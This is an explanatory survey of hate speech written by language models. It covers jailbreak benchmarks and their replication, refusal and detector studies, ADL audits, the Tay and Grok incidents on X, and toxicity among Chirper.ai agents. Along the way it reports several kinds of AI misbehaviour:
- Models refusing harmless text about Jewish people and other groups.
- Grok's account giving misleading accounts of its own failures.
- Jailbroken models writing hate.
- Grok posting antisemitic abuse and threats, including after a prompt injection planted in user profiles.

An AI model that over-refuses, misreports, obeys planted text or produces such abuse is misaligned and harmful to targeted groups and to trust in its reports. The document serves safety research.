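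Besides stopping refusals, the jailbreaks apparently gave GPT-3.5 an abusive manner that it used on whichever group came up, much as a nasty persona does. The model wrote 1,079 hateful texts, but only 918 of the requests it received were for something bad, so at least 161 of the hateful texts must have been answers to requests for something good or neutral. An agent with that manner could post hate without anyone asking for it.

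### The same requests in 2026

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. They used the same requests, jailbreaks and six models, and added three newer models: OpenAI's compact GPT-5-nano and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI and Mistral-7B-Instruct from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Hate, HateBench | Hate, replication | Refusals, HateBench | Refusals, replication |
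|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | not tested | 6 |

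All counts are out of 1,836. The replication misprints GPT-4's earlier count as 312. Only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. It isn't clear what OpenAI changed. HateBench gives only the models' general names, which OpenAI can point to newer versions at any time, and the company may also have changed how its service handles such prompts.

The four older open-weight models are a useful check on the replication, because a downloaded model stays the same. Their hateful outputs rose from 2,241 to 3,346 and their refusals fell from 2,054 to 344, so something in the measurement must have changed.

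One difference is that Becker and colleagues had too many outputs to read, so they used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, to label them. When people checked 900 of its labels, they disagreed with 12.4%. It had marked 58 harmless texts as hate but only 19 hateful texts as harmless. If that pattern holds throughout, the replication's total of 5,054 hateful texts should be nearer 4,300. GPT-5-mini also counted 33 refusals as harmless answers, which accounts for some of the missing refusals. These errors are too small to explain the roughly 50% increase in hateful texts, though they were much more common for OPT, whose count more than doubled. HateBench's public data leave out the refusals, so Becker and colleagues couldn't trace the rest of the difference.

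The results for OpenAI's models are easier to believe because their hate counts fell even though the new labelling raised counts. In the check, people also agreed with all 200 labels for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS.

A count of zero is limited evidence. GPT-5-nano gave 315 answers that weren't refusals, and GPT-OSS gave 316. Each model received 306 requests for something good or neutral without a jailbreak, so they probably answered those and refused nearly everything else, including harmless requests that came with a jailbreak. This shows that both models resist two jailbreaks that HateBench took from earlier research, but newer ones might work better. Each model also received only 306 requests for something bad without a jailbreak, and a model that complied 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in that many tries.

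Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote hate in 68% of its outputs and refused six times. By the same calculation as for GPT-3.5, at least 335 of its hateful texts were responses to requests for positive or neutral text. In ordinary use, six of the nine models wrote all 734 hateful texts, which made up 20% of those six models' outputs. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote none.

All three added models are small, and the replication includes no flagship model from 2026. Within this sample, the developer's safety training seems to matter more than whether a model is open-weight, since GPT-OSS refused as firmly as GPT-5-nano. But users can train the refusals out of their own copies of GPT-OSS.

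### Refusals in other open-weight models

Even small open-weight models refuse plain requests for hate fairly often. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) presents a way to edit a model's parameters so that it refuses a chosen kind of request. Before editing, Google's Gemma-3-4B refused 78% of the requests for hate in a test called SORRY-Bench, and the older Gemma-2-9B refused 96%. Editing Gemma-3-4B to refuse hate raised its rate to 94%. It also raised refusals across all the harmful requests in the test from 54.5% to 77.0%, so the edit was less selective than intended.

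A model from the same Gemma 2 family did much worse against jailbreaks. In *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models* (Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026), Münker and Sartori tried to get antisemitic text from seven open-weight models. They combined a persona with an invented conversation in which such text already seemed normal, and collected 100 outputs per model. A classifier trained on tweets scored each output for hate from 0 to 1. Gemma 2 27B averaged 0.691 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.377, while the other five averaged between 0.162 and 0.289.

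Münker and Sartori conclude that three of the seven models consistently produced harmful text. Average scores don't show how many outputs were hateful, so this result is hard to compare with HateBench's counts. The scores may well be too low. Llama 3.1 70B often imitated academic writing and presented known Holocaust deniers as scholars, which a classifier trained on tweets could easily miss. The larger models were no safer than the smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at staying in character.

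These results make it risky to judge a model by how often it refuses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful ones. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test that covers many kinds of harm besides hate.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with a harmful answer |
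|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers to harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests to be safe.

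The rates were far lower on ToxiGen's statements about minorities, perhaps because reacting to a hateful statement is different from fulfilling a request to write one. DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate of harmful answers for any group was 0.59%. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. The highest rate they found for any model and group was 8.99%, for Airavata on statements about mental disability. But Airavata is weak in general, and the differences between groups can be tiny in a better model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful answers 0.20% of the time about women and 0.04% about Muslims.

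Llama's bigger problem was refusing harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. An agent that did this would avoid insulting Jewish readers, but it would also treat their identity as a forbidden topic.

Refusals can prevent models from removing hate. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which nine models had to rewrite hateful text politely. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts from ParaDetox but 32.5% of those from HateXplain, a collection with many more names of groups. A platform that used a model to tone down posts could therefore fail most often on posts that attack somebody's identity.

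### ADL's tests

In ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts about antisemitism, weapons and other dangerous subjects, and repeated each prompt ten times. They combined three rates into a guardrail score:

score = R × refusals + E × (1 − evasions) + (1 − R − E) × (1 − harmful content)

R and E are weights that vary with the prompt. An evasion is an answer that uses a disclaimer as cover, such as "for educational purposes only". Microsoft's Phi-4 had the best overall score, 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 had the worst, 57.

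The formula gives points for refusing, so a model that refuses everything scores 100, while one that answers every antisemitic question with a careful rebuttal gets none of those points. GPT-OSS-20b scored 99 because it refused almost everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results. ADL reduced this problem by giving refusals less weight for prompts that have a legitimate answer.

ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models for comparison. GPT-4o refused 82% of the time, produced no harmful content and scored 94. The newer GPT-5 refused 69% of the time, had a harmful content rate of 26% and scored 75, below Phi-4. The method may have caused much of this apparent decline. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where an older model would refuse, and ADL found that it often addressed an antisemitic trope within its answer. The software that measured harmful content searched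 for words such as "racist" and "discriminate", which are also needed to explain what is wrong with a trope. People reviewed some of the results, but ADL accepts that errors probably remain.

The results for single prompts are easier to interpret. Requests for Holocaust denial produced harmful content 14% of the time, compared with 68% for a request about untraceable guns and silencers. The models were apparently better at recognising Holocaust denial, a familiar form of hate, than a request about illegal weapons. None of the open-weight models refused a question built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, which is a failure only if they went along with the theory instead of correcting it.

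Between August and October 2025, ADL tested six chatbots for a separate index that looks at ordinary users instead of people trying to misuse a model. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) gives Claude the highest score, 80 out of 100. Grok came last, according to the OECD. All six were better at refuting old claims about Jews than at countering other extremist ideas. On average they did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries repeated the arguments for a hateful theory without any sign that it was false or harmful.

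This weakness is relevant to agents on a social platform, which spend much of their time reacting to text others have written. An agent might refuse to invent a conspiracy theory but still repeat one when summarising a thread.

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, ADL also put eight questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in English and Persian. It published the results that July in *Lost in Translation*. The chatbots usually identified and rejected antisemitic premises in English, but all four did so less readily in Persian. One question used a common Persian insult that means "Jew-like". Gemini's English answers called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy.

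ADL suggests that Persian training text often uses the insult and rarely criticises it, so a model learns to treat it as an ordinary word. Grok's answers fit this explanation. In English it firmly denied that the American president was a puppet of the Jews, but in one Persian answer it denied this only "in the strictest sense". Some of the gap between the languages had nothing to do with antisemitism. The Persian answers were shorter and sometimes gave no sign that the war had begun, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian.

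The comparison shows a difference in tone but doesn't measure how large it is. ADL reports no rates, and its researchers read most of the Persian answers in machine translation, with a native speaker checking a sample of 20. The number of answers is also uncertain, because ADL gives it as 800, but asking four chatbots eight questions ten times each in two languages would yield 640. The chatbots were failing to object to hate speech more than writing it. Still, an operator who tests agents only in English could easily miss this problem.

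### Detectors on machine-written text

Shen and colleagues removed the refusals from their data and ran the remaining 7,838 texts through eight detectors. Their F1 is an average of two F1 scores, one for finding hateful texts and one for finding harmless ones. For comparison, they tested the detectors on posts people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All machine text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Text by people |
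|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify, original | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

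All eight detectors did better overall on machine-written text than on human posts, even though most were trained on human posts. Shen and colleagues found that the human posts varied more. The machine-written texts were all responses to the same six requests, and about 91% of the hateful ones came from jailbroken models, which tend to write bluntly. HateBench therefore provides little evidence about how well detectors catch polite, implicit hate like that in ToxiGen.

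The exception is GPT-4. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and the score of OpenAI's own detector fell almost as much. Swearing seems to be the main cause, since 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. A jailbroken model may swear even in a compliment, and a detector can mistake the swearing for abuse.

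Perspective correctly labelled only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. It wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts. GPT-4 wrote only 321 hateful texts, so even if Perspective had caught every one, more than half of the texts it flagged would have been harmless. The low threshold for Perspective in HateBench's code, 0.356, probably added to the false alarms.

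Shen and colleagues take GPT-4's results as a sign that detectors work less well on newer models. They also note that its text was less predictable and used a wider vocabulary. Both the model's age and its style could matter, but the conclusion rests on one newer model, and TweetHate's F1 fell only slightly, from 0.840 on GPT-3.5 to 0.824 on GPT-4. The problem may depend less on a model's age than on how it writes when jailbroken. An LLM-run platform could have the same problem without jailbreaks if its users like to give their agents foul-mouthed but friendly personas.

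Perspective also has a length limit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. GPT-4's texts averaged 48 words, so most would fit. Dolly2's averaged 107 words in HateBench and 182 in the replication, so Perspective probably didn't score the end of many of them. An agent's post that starts politely and turns abusive only after the cutoff would get a low score.

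Becker and colleagues ran the detectors on HateBench's original texts and got similar results. Perspective's F1 was 0.819, compared with 0.821 in HateBench, and TweetHate again came first. On their new texts, the best detector was OpenAI's current moderation model, with an F1 of 0.891. They warn that this lead may be partly artificial, because the labels came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Any mistakes the two models share would count as correct answers.

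HateBench also states that detectors still do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech in the test, so researchers can use its text only to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. We don't know whether detectors would recognise hate speech from a current flagship model, and safer models make this harder to test because researchers can't easily get examples.

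### Harmless sentences about gay people

To find out which words influence detectors most, Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time in 1,000 texts with a placeholder and measured how much the detectors' scores changed. The most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's detector and TweetHate was "gay". Other group names also ranked near the top, as did insults such as "inferior". Perspective's F1 on machine-written text ranged from 0.933 for texts about Christians to 0.667 for texts about gay people.

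In the replication, every detector except BERT-HateXplain did badly on texts about gay people, mainly because of false alarms. Detectors wrongly flagged one text whose speaker called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about this group and wrongly flagged 508. Those counts can't be right, since they add up to 595 and neither dataset has more than 486 outputs about any one group. The false alarms may still be real, since Welbl and colleagues also found false alarms with the word "gay" in 2021.

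The problem disappeared when Becker and colleagues went back to HateBench's original results, so they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen. For each detector, they had picked the threshold with the best F1 over all the texts. Such a threshold can work well on average but be much too low for one group, if detectors give higher scores to harmless text that names that group. A platform that removed every flagged post would then silence agents, and any people, who write about being gay. Checking false alarms separately for each group before using the detector would reveal this.

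These scores are for text that nobody had tried to disguise. Shen and colleagues altered hateful texts to get them past Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's detector, and usually succeeded. Becker and colleagues broadly confirmed this, and OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly harder to fool than the old one.

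## Tay and Grok: chatbots that posted hate on a public network

The chatbots Tay, from Microsoft, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted hateful replies from their official accounts on X, which was called Twitter when Tay was active. Anyone could read these replies, whereas the hateful texts in HateBench stayed in the researchers' files.

### Tay's 16 hours

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016. It wasn't a large language model, since OpenAI's first GPT model came out two years later. Microsoft gave few details of how Tay worked. According to Fortune (2016), the company had trained it on anonymised public data, expected it to improve as more people talked to it, and stored its conversations so it could adapt to each person.

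Users soon discovered that Tay would repeat anything on command, and they used this to make it tweet racist and sexist messages. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know whether the developers built in this behavior or Tay learned it. Tay also produced offensive messages without being told to repeat them. For example, it denied the Holocaust when a user asked whether it had happened. A program that learns from its users will learn abuse if enough of them are abusive. Tay had canned answers for some sensitive subjects, but these only help with subjects the developers have thought of.

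Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to check. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Microsoft had some reason to expect better, because its earlier chatbot Xiaoice had talked with 15 million people in China, apparently without a major incident. A week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online, then shut it down again after it got stuck tweeting the same sentence several times a second.

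### Grok's first scandals

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, explains how it works on the network: a user asks a question in a post, tags @grok, and often gets a public reply of under 450 characters. Many people use it to check whether another post is true.

Users can influence Grok without teaching it anything. The model's input includes the thread they are writing in and xAI's standing instructions, and both can change the next reply.

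Grok's instructions had already caused trouble twice in 2025. In February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. In May, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. It promised to publish them and to stop employees from changing them without review.

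Grok also cast doubt that month on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

### July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Czopek reports that over that weekend the company gave Grok new public instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname had mocked children who died in floods in Texas. Grok attributed the comments to a woman in a screenshot and hinted that her surname explained them. According to CBS News, several users asked what Grok meant, and it replied with an antisemitic generalisation about people with such names. When another user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok recommended Hitler. Czopek quotes a further reply in which Grok approved of the methods Hitler had used in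 the Holocaust.

Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. It repeated the old claim that Jews control Hollywood, according to the Associated Press report *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (PBS News, 2025).

Users pointed out that Grok had identified the wrong person. It posted several acknowledgements of the mistake but then continued to post antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation. Grok's earlier posts may well have remained in its input, which would help explain this, since one correction doesn't cancel the effect of several hostile examples.

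Some of the abuse targeted people who could read it. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, describes a widely viewed thread in which Grok tagged a real account as belonging to the woman in the screenshot. Grok also wrote graphic fantasies about raping Will Stancil, a political analyst in Minnesota, and gave advice on breaking into his home, at other users' request. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Stancil considered suing.

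xAI later said that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours, by coincidence as long as Tay's first run. The page *groks instructies*, which reproduces most of xAI's statement, gives the exact times. The update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI turned off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day. Staff had noticed the problem that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after that.

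Many of the posts then disappeared from X. xAI said it was removing "inappropriate posts" and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The company doesn't seem to have published a count of the hateful replies, so people outside it can't tell what share of Grok's output they made up.

### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI's full explanation came at the end of that week, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said the language model itself was not the cause. An update to other code had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and singled out three of the old instructions:

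- to speak bluntly, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging

The second instruction is probably harmless in most threads. A chatbot that matches the user's tone will be cheerful with cheerful people and formal with formal ones. In a hateful thread, the same instruction pushes the model toward a hateful reply, although safety training still makes a polite answer or a refusal more likely. According to xAI, Grok prioritized matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

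The effect can also build on itself. Once Grok has posted a hostile reply, the thread contains both the troll's post and Grok's own. The next user may ask only what Grok meant, but the tone for Grok to match is now worse, partly because of its own post. The thread about the surname went much like this.

In the troll experiments by Tsirmpas and colleagues, an instruction to respond to toxic comments made ordinary agents more toxic. Grok's case suggests that an instruction can have this effect without mentioning toxicity.

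xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The company published no results from its ablations, so we don't know how much each line contributed. The new public instructions from the weekend before encouraged similar behavior to the old line about political correctness, and xAI didn't separate their effects in its statement. Engadget also notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, which is harder to explain as matching a user's tone.

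On 9 July, Musk emphasized a different problem, writing that Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate. Both accounts can be true, since the instructions made users' provocations more effective.

xAI supported its claim about the model by pointing out that its other services were unaffected. This is decent evidence that the setup on X mattered, but those services also didn't put Grok into public threads full of trolls. Another model might have resisted the same instructions, just as some models refuse a harmful persona that others accept. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site where Czopek's article appeared, told Czopek that part of Grok's training text came from X, where conspiracy theories are common. Grok may therefore have had more of this material to draw on.

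xAI deleted the old instructions, reran simulated versions of the threads that had caused the trouble, and added more monitoring and checks before release. It also promised to publish the new instructions, as it had in May. Publication alone would not have prevented the July failure, because the harmful lines came from code that added them to the published ones. Anyone auditing an agent has to look at the complete input the model receives.

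### Abuse on request in March 2026

In March 2026, football fans in Britain asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about rival clubs. Grok responded with abuse about the Munich air disaster of 1958, the Heysel stadium disaster, and the death of the Liverpool player Diogo Jota. It also blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. An inquest had cleared the fans in 2016, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* points out. According to a Sky News report carried by Roch Valley Radio, an account with Celtic branding got a similar post about the 1971 disaster at the stadium of Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals.

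Social Media Today links the posts to Grok's "unhinged mode", a feature that lets users request vulgar "roasts" of any person or group. This time, no accidental instruction was needed, because the feature already offered something close to this kind of abuse, although xAI presumably didn't intend it to target dead football fans.

LBC reports that Grok's account defended the Hillsborough post by saying it wasn't hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. The post would be harassment rather than hate speech by the usual definitions. But the defence doesn't cover the profane posts about Islam and Hinduism, some with racist abuse, that Vibe 107.6 reports Sky News also found.

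X deleted the posts that Sky News flagged, and Grok stopped replying to some requests for vulgarity. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported on 9 March that other posts were still visible after two clubs had complained. Sky News found no announcement of a change to Grok's safeguards.

### Text planted in profiles in August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Grok posted a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation that he watched child sexual abuse material. According to IBTimes UK (2026), users had put the text in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat it.

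The trick is very close to the one that worked on Tay ten years earlier. The main difference is that Grok's users could leave the hostile text in their profiles and send a request that looked harmless, whereas Tay's users typed it in a message to the bot. A filter that checked only the request might not flag it.

Grok blamed the incident on a "prompt-injection glitch", according to David (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. Prompt injection means planting text in something a model will read, such as a web page or a profile, to control what the model does. The label fits reasonably well, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence. In July 2025, Grok's account blamed its posts about Hitler on "an earlier model iteration", while xAI later blamed instructions unrelated to the model's version. When X briefly suspended the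 account in August 2025, Grok suggested that screenshots of the suspension were fabricated, according to Futurism's *Grok Me This*. xAI itself doesn't seem to have explained the August 2026 incident.

| Incident | Main cause of the abuse | What a filter on the user's request would see | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The operator's instructions, combined with hostile threads | Often an ordinary question | xAI |
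| March 2026 | Users' open requests for vulgarity | The request for abuse | Grok's account, in defence of the posts |
| August 2026 | Hostile text in users' profiles | A harmless-looking request | Grok's account |

xAI could fix the July 2025 failure itself because it controlled the instructions and could delete them. The company can't control what people write in their profiles, so it can only decide whether Grok reads the profiles, how Grok should treat their contents, and whether to check a reply before posting it.

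Checking the finished reply should have been the easiest defence in August 2026, since a call to kill a named man is explicit. xAI had said in July 2025 that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted. Perhaps that filter no longer worked or never covered this case. A filter built only for hate speech could miss a threat against Musk.

### What changes when a chatbot replies in public

When someone gets a chatbot to write abuse in a private chat, usually only they see it. On X, the target may see it too, as Stancil did, along with anyone following the thread. Deleting the post doesn't fully undo this, because people share screenshots. The ADL warned in July 2025 that Grok's posts would encourage the antisemitism already growing on X. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

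The audience also gives people a reason to provoke the bot. A fan who gets Grok to insult a rival club can show the result to other fans, who may try to outdo it. With enough people trying, even a fairly reliable model will fail at some point. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Someone who tries ten times in private has about a 1% chance of getting an insult. If 5,000 people each try once in public, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The real chance is probably higher, since everyone can see which attempts worked and copy them.

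Fast replies make this harder to contain. If a moderator removes a bad post after an hour, users may already have asked a dozen follow-up questions and received a dozen new replies. Private chats can also escalate, as in the toxicity rabbit hole, but only one person is prompting the chatbot.

An official account also lends a post some authority. xAI lists fact-checking among Grok's typical uses, so some readers may have thought its false claim about Hillsborough had been checked. The company adds to the confusion by using Grok's account for its own announcements. In July 2025, the same account posted praise of Hitler, a retraction written by the model and, a few days later, the company's apology. Even Maginative, a site that covers AI, said only that the apology appeared to be an official statement from xAI.

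Finally, public posts can later become a chatbot's input. After the July scandal, users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes gave that as its name. Willison (2025) quotes xAI, which explained this and announced that it had changed the instructions again. Posts left online after the first failure caused a smaller one a week later, without anyone planting text for Grok to find.

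### Action by courts and governments

Turkey acted first, on 9 July 2025, when a criminal court approved a request from Ankara's public prosecutor to restrict Grok. The chatbot had posted vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk. The Associated Press called the order a ban on Grok, but Maginative describes a narrower block on some of its content. Ankara's prosecutors also opened an investigation, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026).

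On the same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and suggested that X could be fined. A Commission spokesman said the Commission took the complaint extremely seriously and that X had a legal duty to assess and reduce such risks. It isn't clear whether the Turkish investigation or the Polish complaint led to any penalty.

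Both governments were reacting mainly to insults against politicians and public figures. Ridicule of political leaders is not hate speech under the UN's definition, although Gawkowski spoke of a new level of hate speech. Grok's praise of Hitler clearly met that definition. It drew complaints from users and the ADL, and X removed posts in response, according to KSL's *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints*.

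The British government called the football posts of March 2026 "sickening and irresponsible". It said the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on harmful online content, covers chatbots that let users share content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, knew of the posts. Under the act, it can impose fines and, in extreme cases, ask a court to block a service. On 9 March, MPs on the foreign affairs committee questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, about the posts.

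On 14 October 2026, Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, although X was responding faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The warning covers posts on X in general, not Grok's text specifically. Officials have gone further over Grok's sexualised images. Two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over them in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

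## Chirper.ai: toxic posts on a network of AI agents

Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, is a site much like X, but a language model runs every account. People create the agents and can read the agents' posts.

To create an agent, a person writes a short description of its identity, interests and personality. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform adds standing instructions to this description, telling the agent to act autonomously, pursue its own goals and build relationships. The software then repeatedly prompts the model to choose an action and offers a few options, such as recent posts to like or accounts to follow. It also gives the model short summaries of other agents and a note on whether earlier encounters with them went well or badly.

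The agents don't act entirely on their own, though. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that lets creators send an agent to comment on a particular post. A creator can therefore use an agent to start an argument, and the resulting comment looks like any other in the data.

The models behind the agents are now old. The agents ran on ChatGPT in the site's first months, and the platform began moving to open-weight models around July 2023. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) report in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* that Nous-Capybara, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content they collected. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that Deshpande and colleagues tested with personas, wrote 34.7%. Eight other models wrote the rest, with GPT-4 at only 0.3%.

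Fadaei and colleagues write that the platform mainly used Claude 3.7 in the year they studied. That can't be right, because their data end in April 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in 2025. About nine months after the launch, Chirper announced a new direction for the site in a blog post, *From AI Social Network to Simulated AI World*.

### Four studies, four rates

Four studies have measured toxic text on Chirper.ai, and their headline figures range from 1.3% to 61%. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023) covered the site's first three months. Zhu and colleagues started from the accounts the site recommended and followed links to others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) used about a year of English posts. Coppolillo and colleagues used posts and comments from about 75,000 agents created by more than 30,000 people.

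| Study | Agents | Texts | Detector and threshold | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 37,000 | 0.5 million posts in one crawl and 1.9 million in another, April–June 2023 | Perspective at 0.5, with a second detector for Chinese | Under 3% of texts toxic |
| Zhu and colleagues | 65,856 | 7.8 million posts and comments | Perspective and OpenAI Moderation at 0.5 | 1.3% of texts toxic, 1.5% harassing |
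| Hashemi and Macy | About 32,000 | 7 million posts, April 2023–May 2024 | Perspective at 0.5 | 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | About 75,000 | 10.4 million posts and comments, about 8 million of them in English | Detoxify, top tenth of scores | 61% of agents wrote at least one toxic reply |

The 31% and 61% figures are shares of agents, while the lower figures are shares of texts. One toxic post is enough for an agent to be counted. Hashemi and Macy's agents wrote about 220 posts each on average. If every post had the same 1.3% chance of being toxic, about 94% of agents with 220 posts would have written at least one toxic post, but only 31% of all agents did. Part of the gap comes from agents that posted little, but it also suggests that some agents are much more prone to toxicity than others.

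Li and colleagues also report a far lower share of toxic accounts, under 1%, with the rest benign. They describe the benign accounts as ones that never posted anything toxic. But the chart they refer to shows each account's average score, and a few insults among dozens of polite posts barely change an average. The site also still ran on ChatGPT then, and the accounts were at most three months old. The contrast between under 1% and 31% is therefore weak evidence that the agents got worse.

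The 61% figure depends on an unusual threshold. Coppolillo and colleagues called a text toxic if its Detoxify score was higher than 90% of all the scores. By this definition, a tenth of the content on any network is toxic, however polite the network is. Of 8 million English texts, about 800,000 count as toxic. At the 1.3% rate that Zhu and colleagues found with Perspective, about 104,000 would.

The audit doesn't give the score at the 90th percentile, but it may well be low, since Li and colleagues found that most texts on the site scored below 0.1 on Perspective. Low thresholds are used elsewhere, as in *ShareChat* (2025), which describes a collection of chatbot conversations and uses 0.1 with Detoxify. But when "toxic" means the top tenth of scores, an agent that wrote ten replies with randomly assigned scores would have a 65% chance of at least one "toxic" reply. So the 61% doesn't show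 how many agents were abusive in the ordinary sense. Coppolillo and colleagues state that their findings hold with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but they don't print those results, and the 61% would almost certainly fall at that threshold.

All four collections may be incomplete. Fadaei and colleagues obtained records of more than 140 million posts, comments and reposts from a single year, over ten times as many as Coppolillo and colleagues had. It isn't clear why the totals differ so much. If the larger total is right, the smaller collections could have big gaps in an agent's history.

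### Worse than people?

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues collected about 16 million posts from 2024 on the largest server of Mastodon, an X-like network whose users are mostly people. Harassing text made up 1.5% of what Chirper.ai's agents wrote and 0.4% of what Mastodon's bot accounts wrote. The agents also produced more insults, profanity and toxic text than the bots, but not more violent text. The most common kinds of abuse were mostly the same among the agents as among Mastodon's human users.

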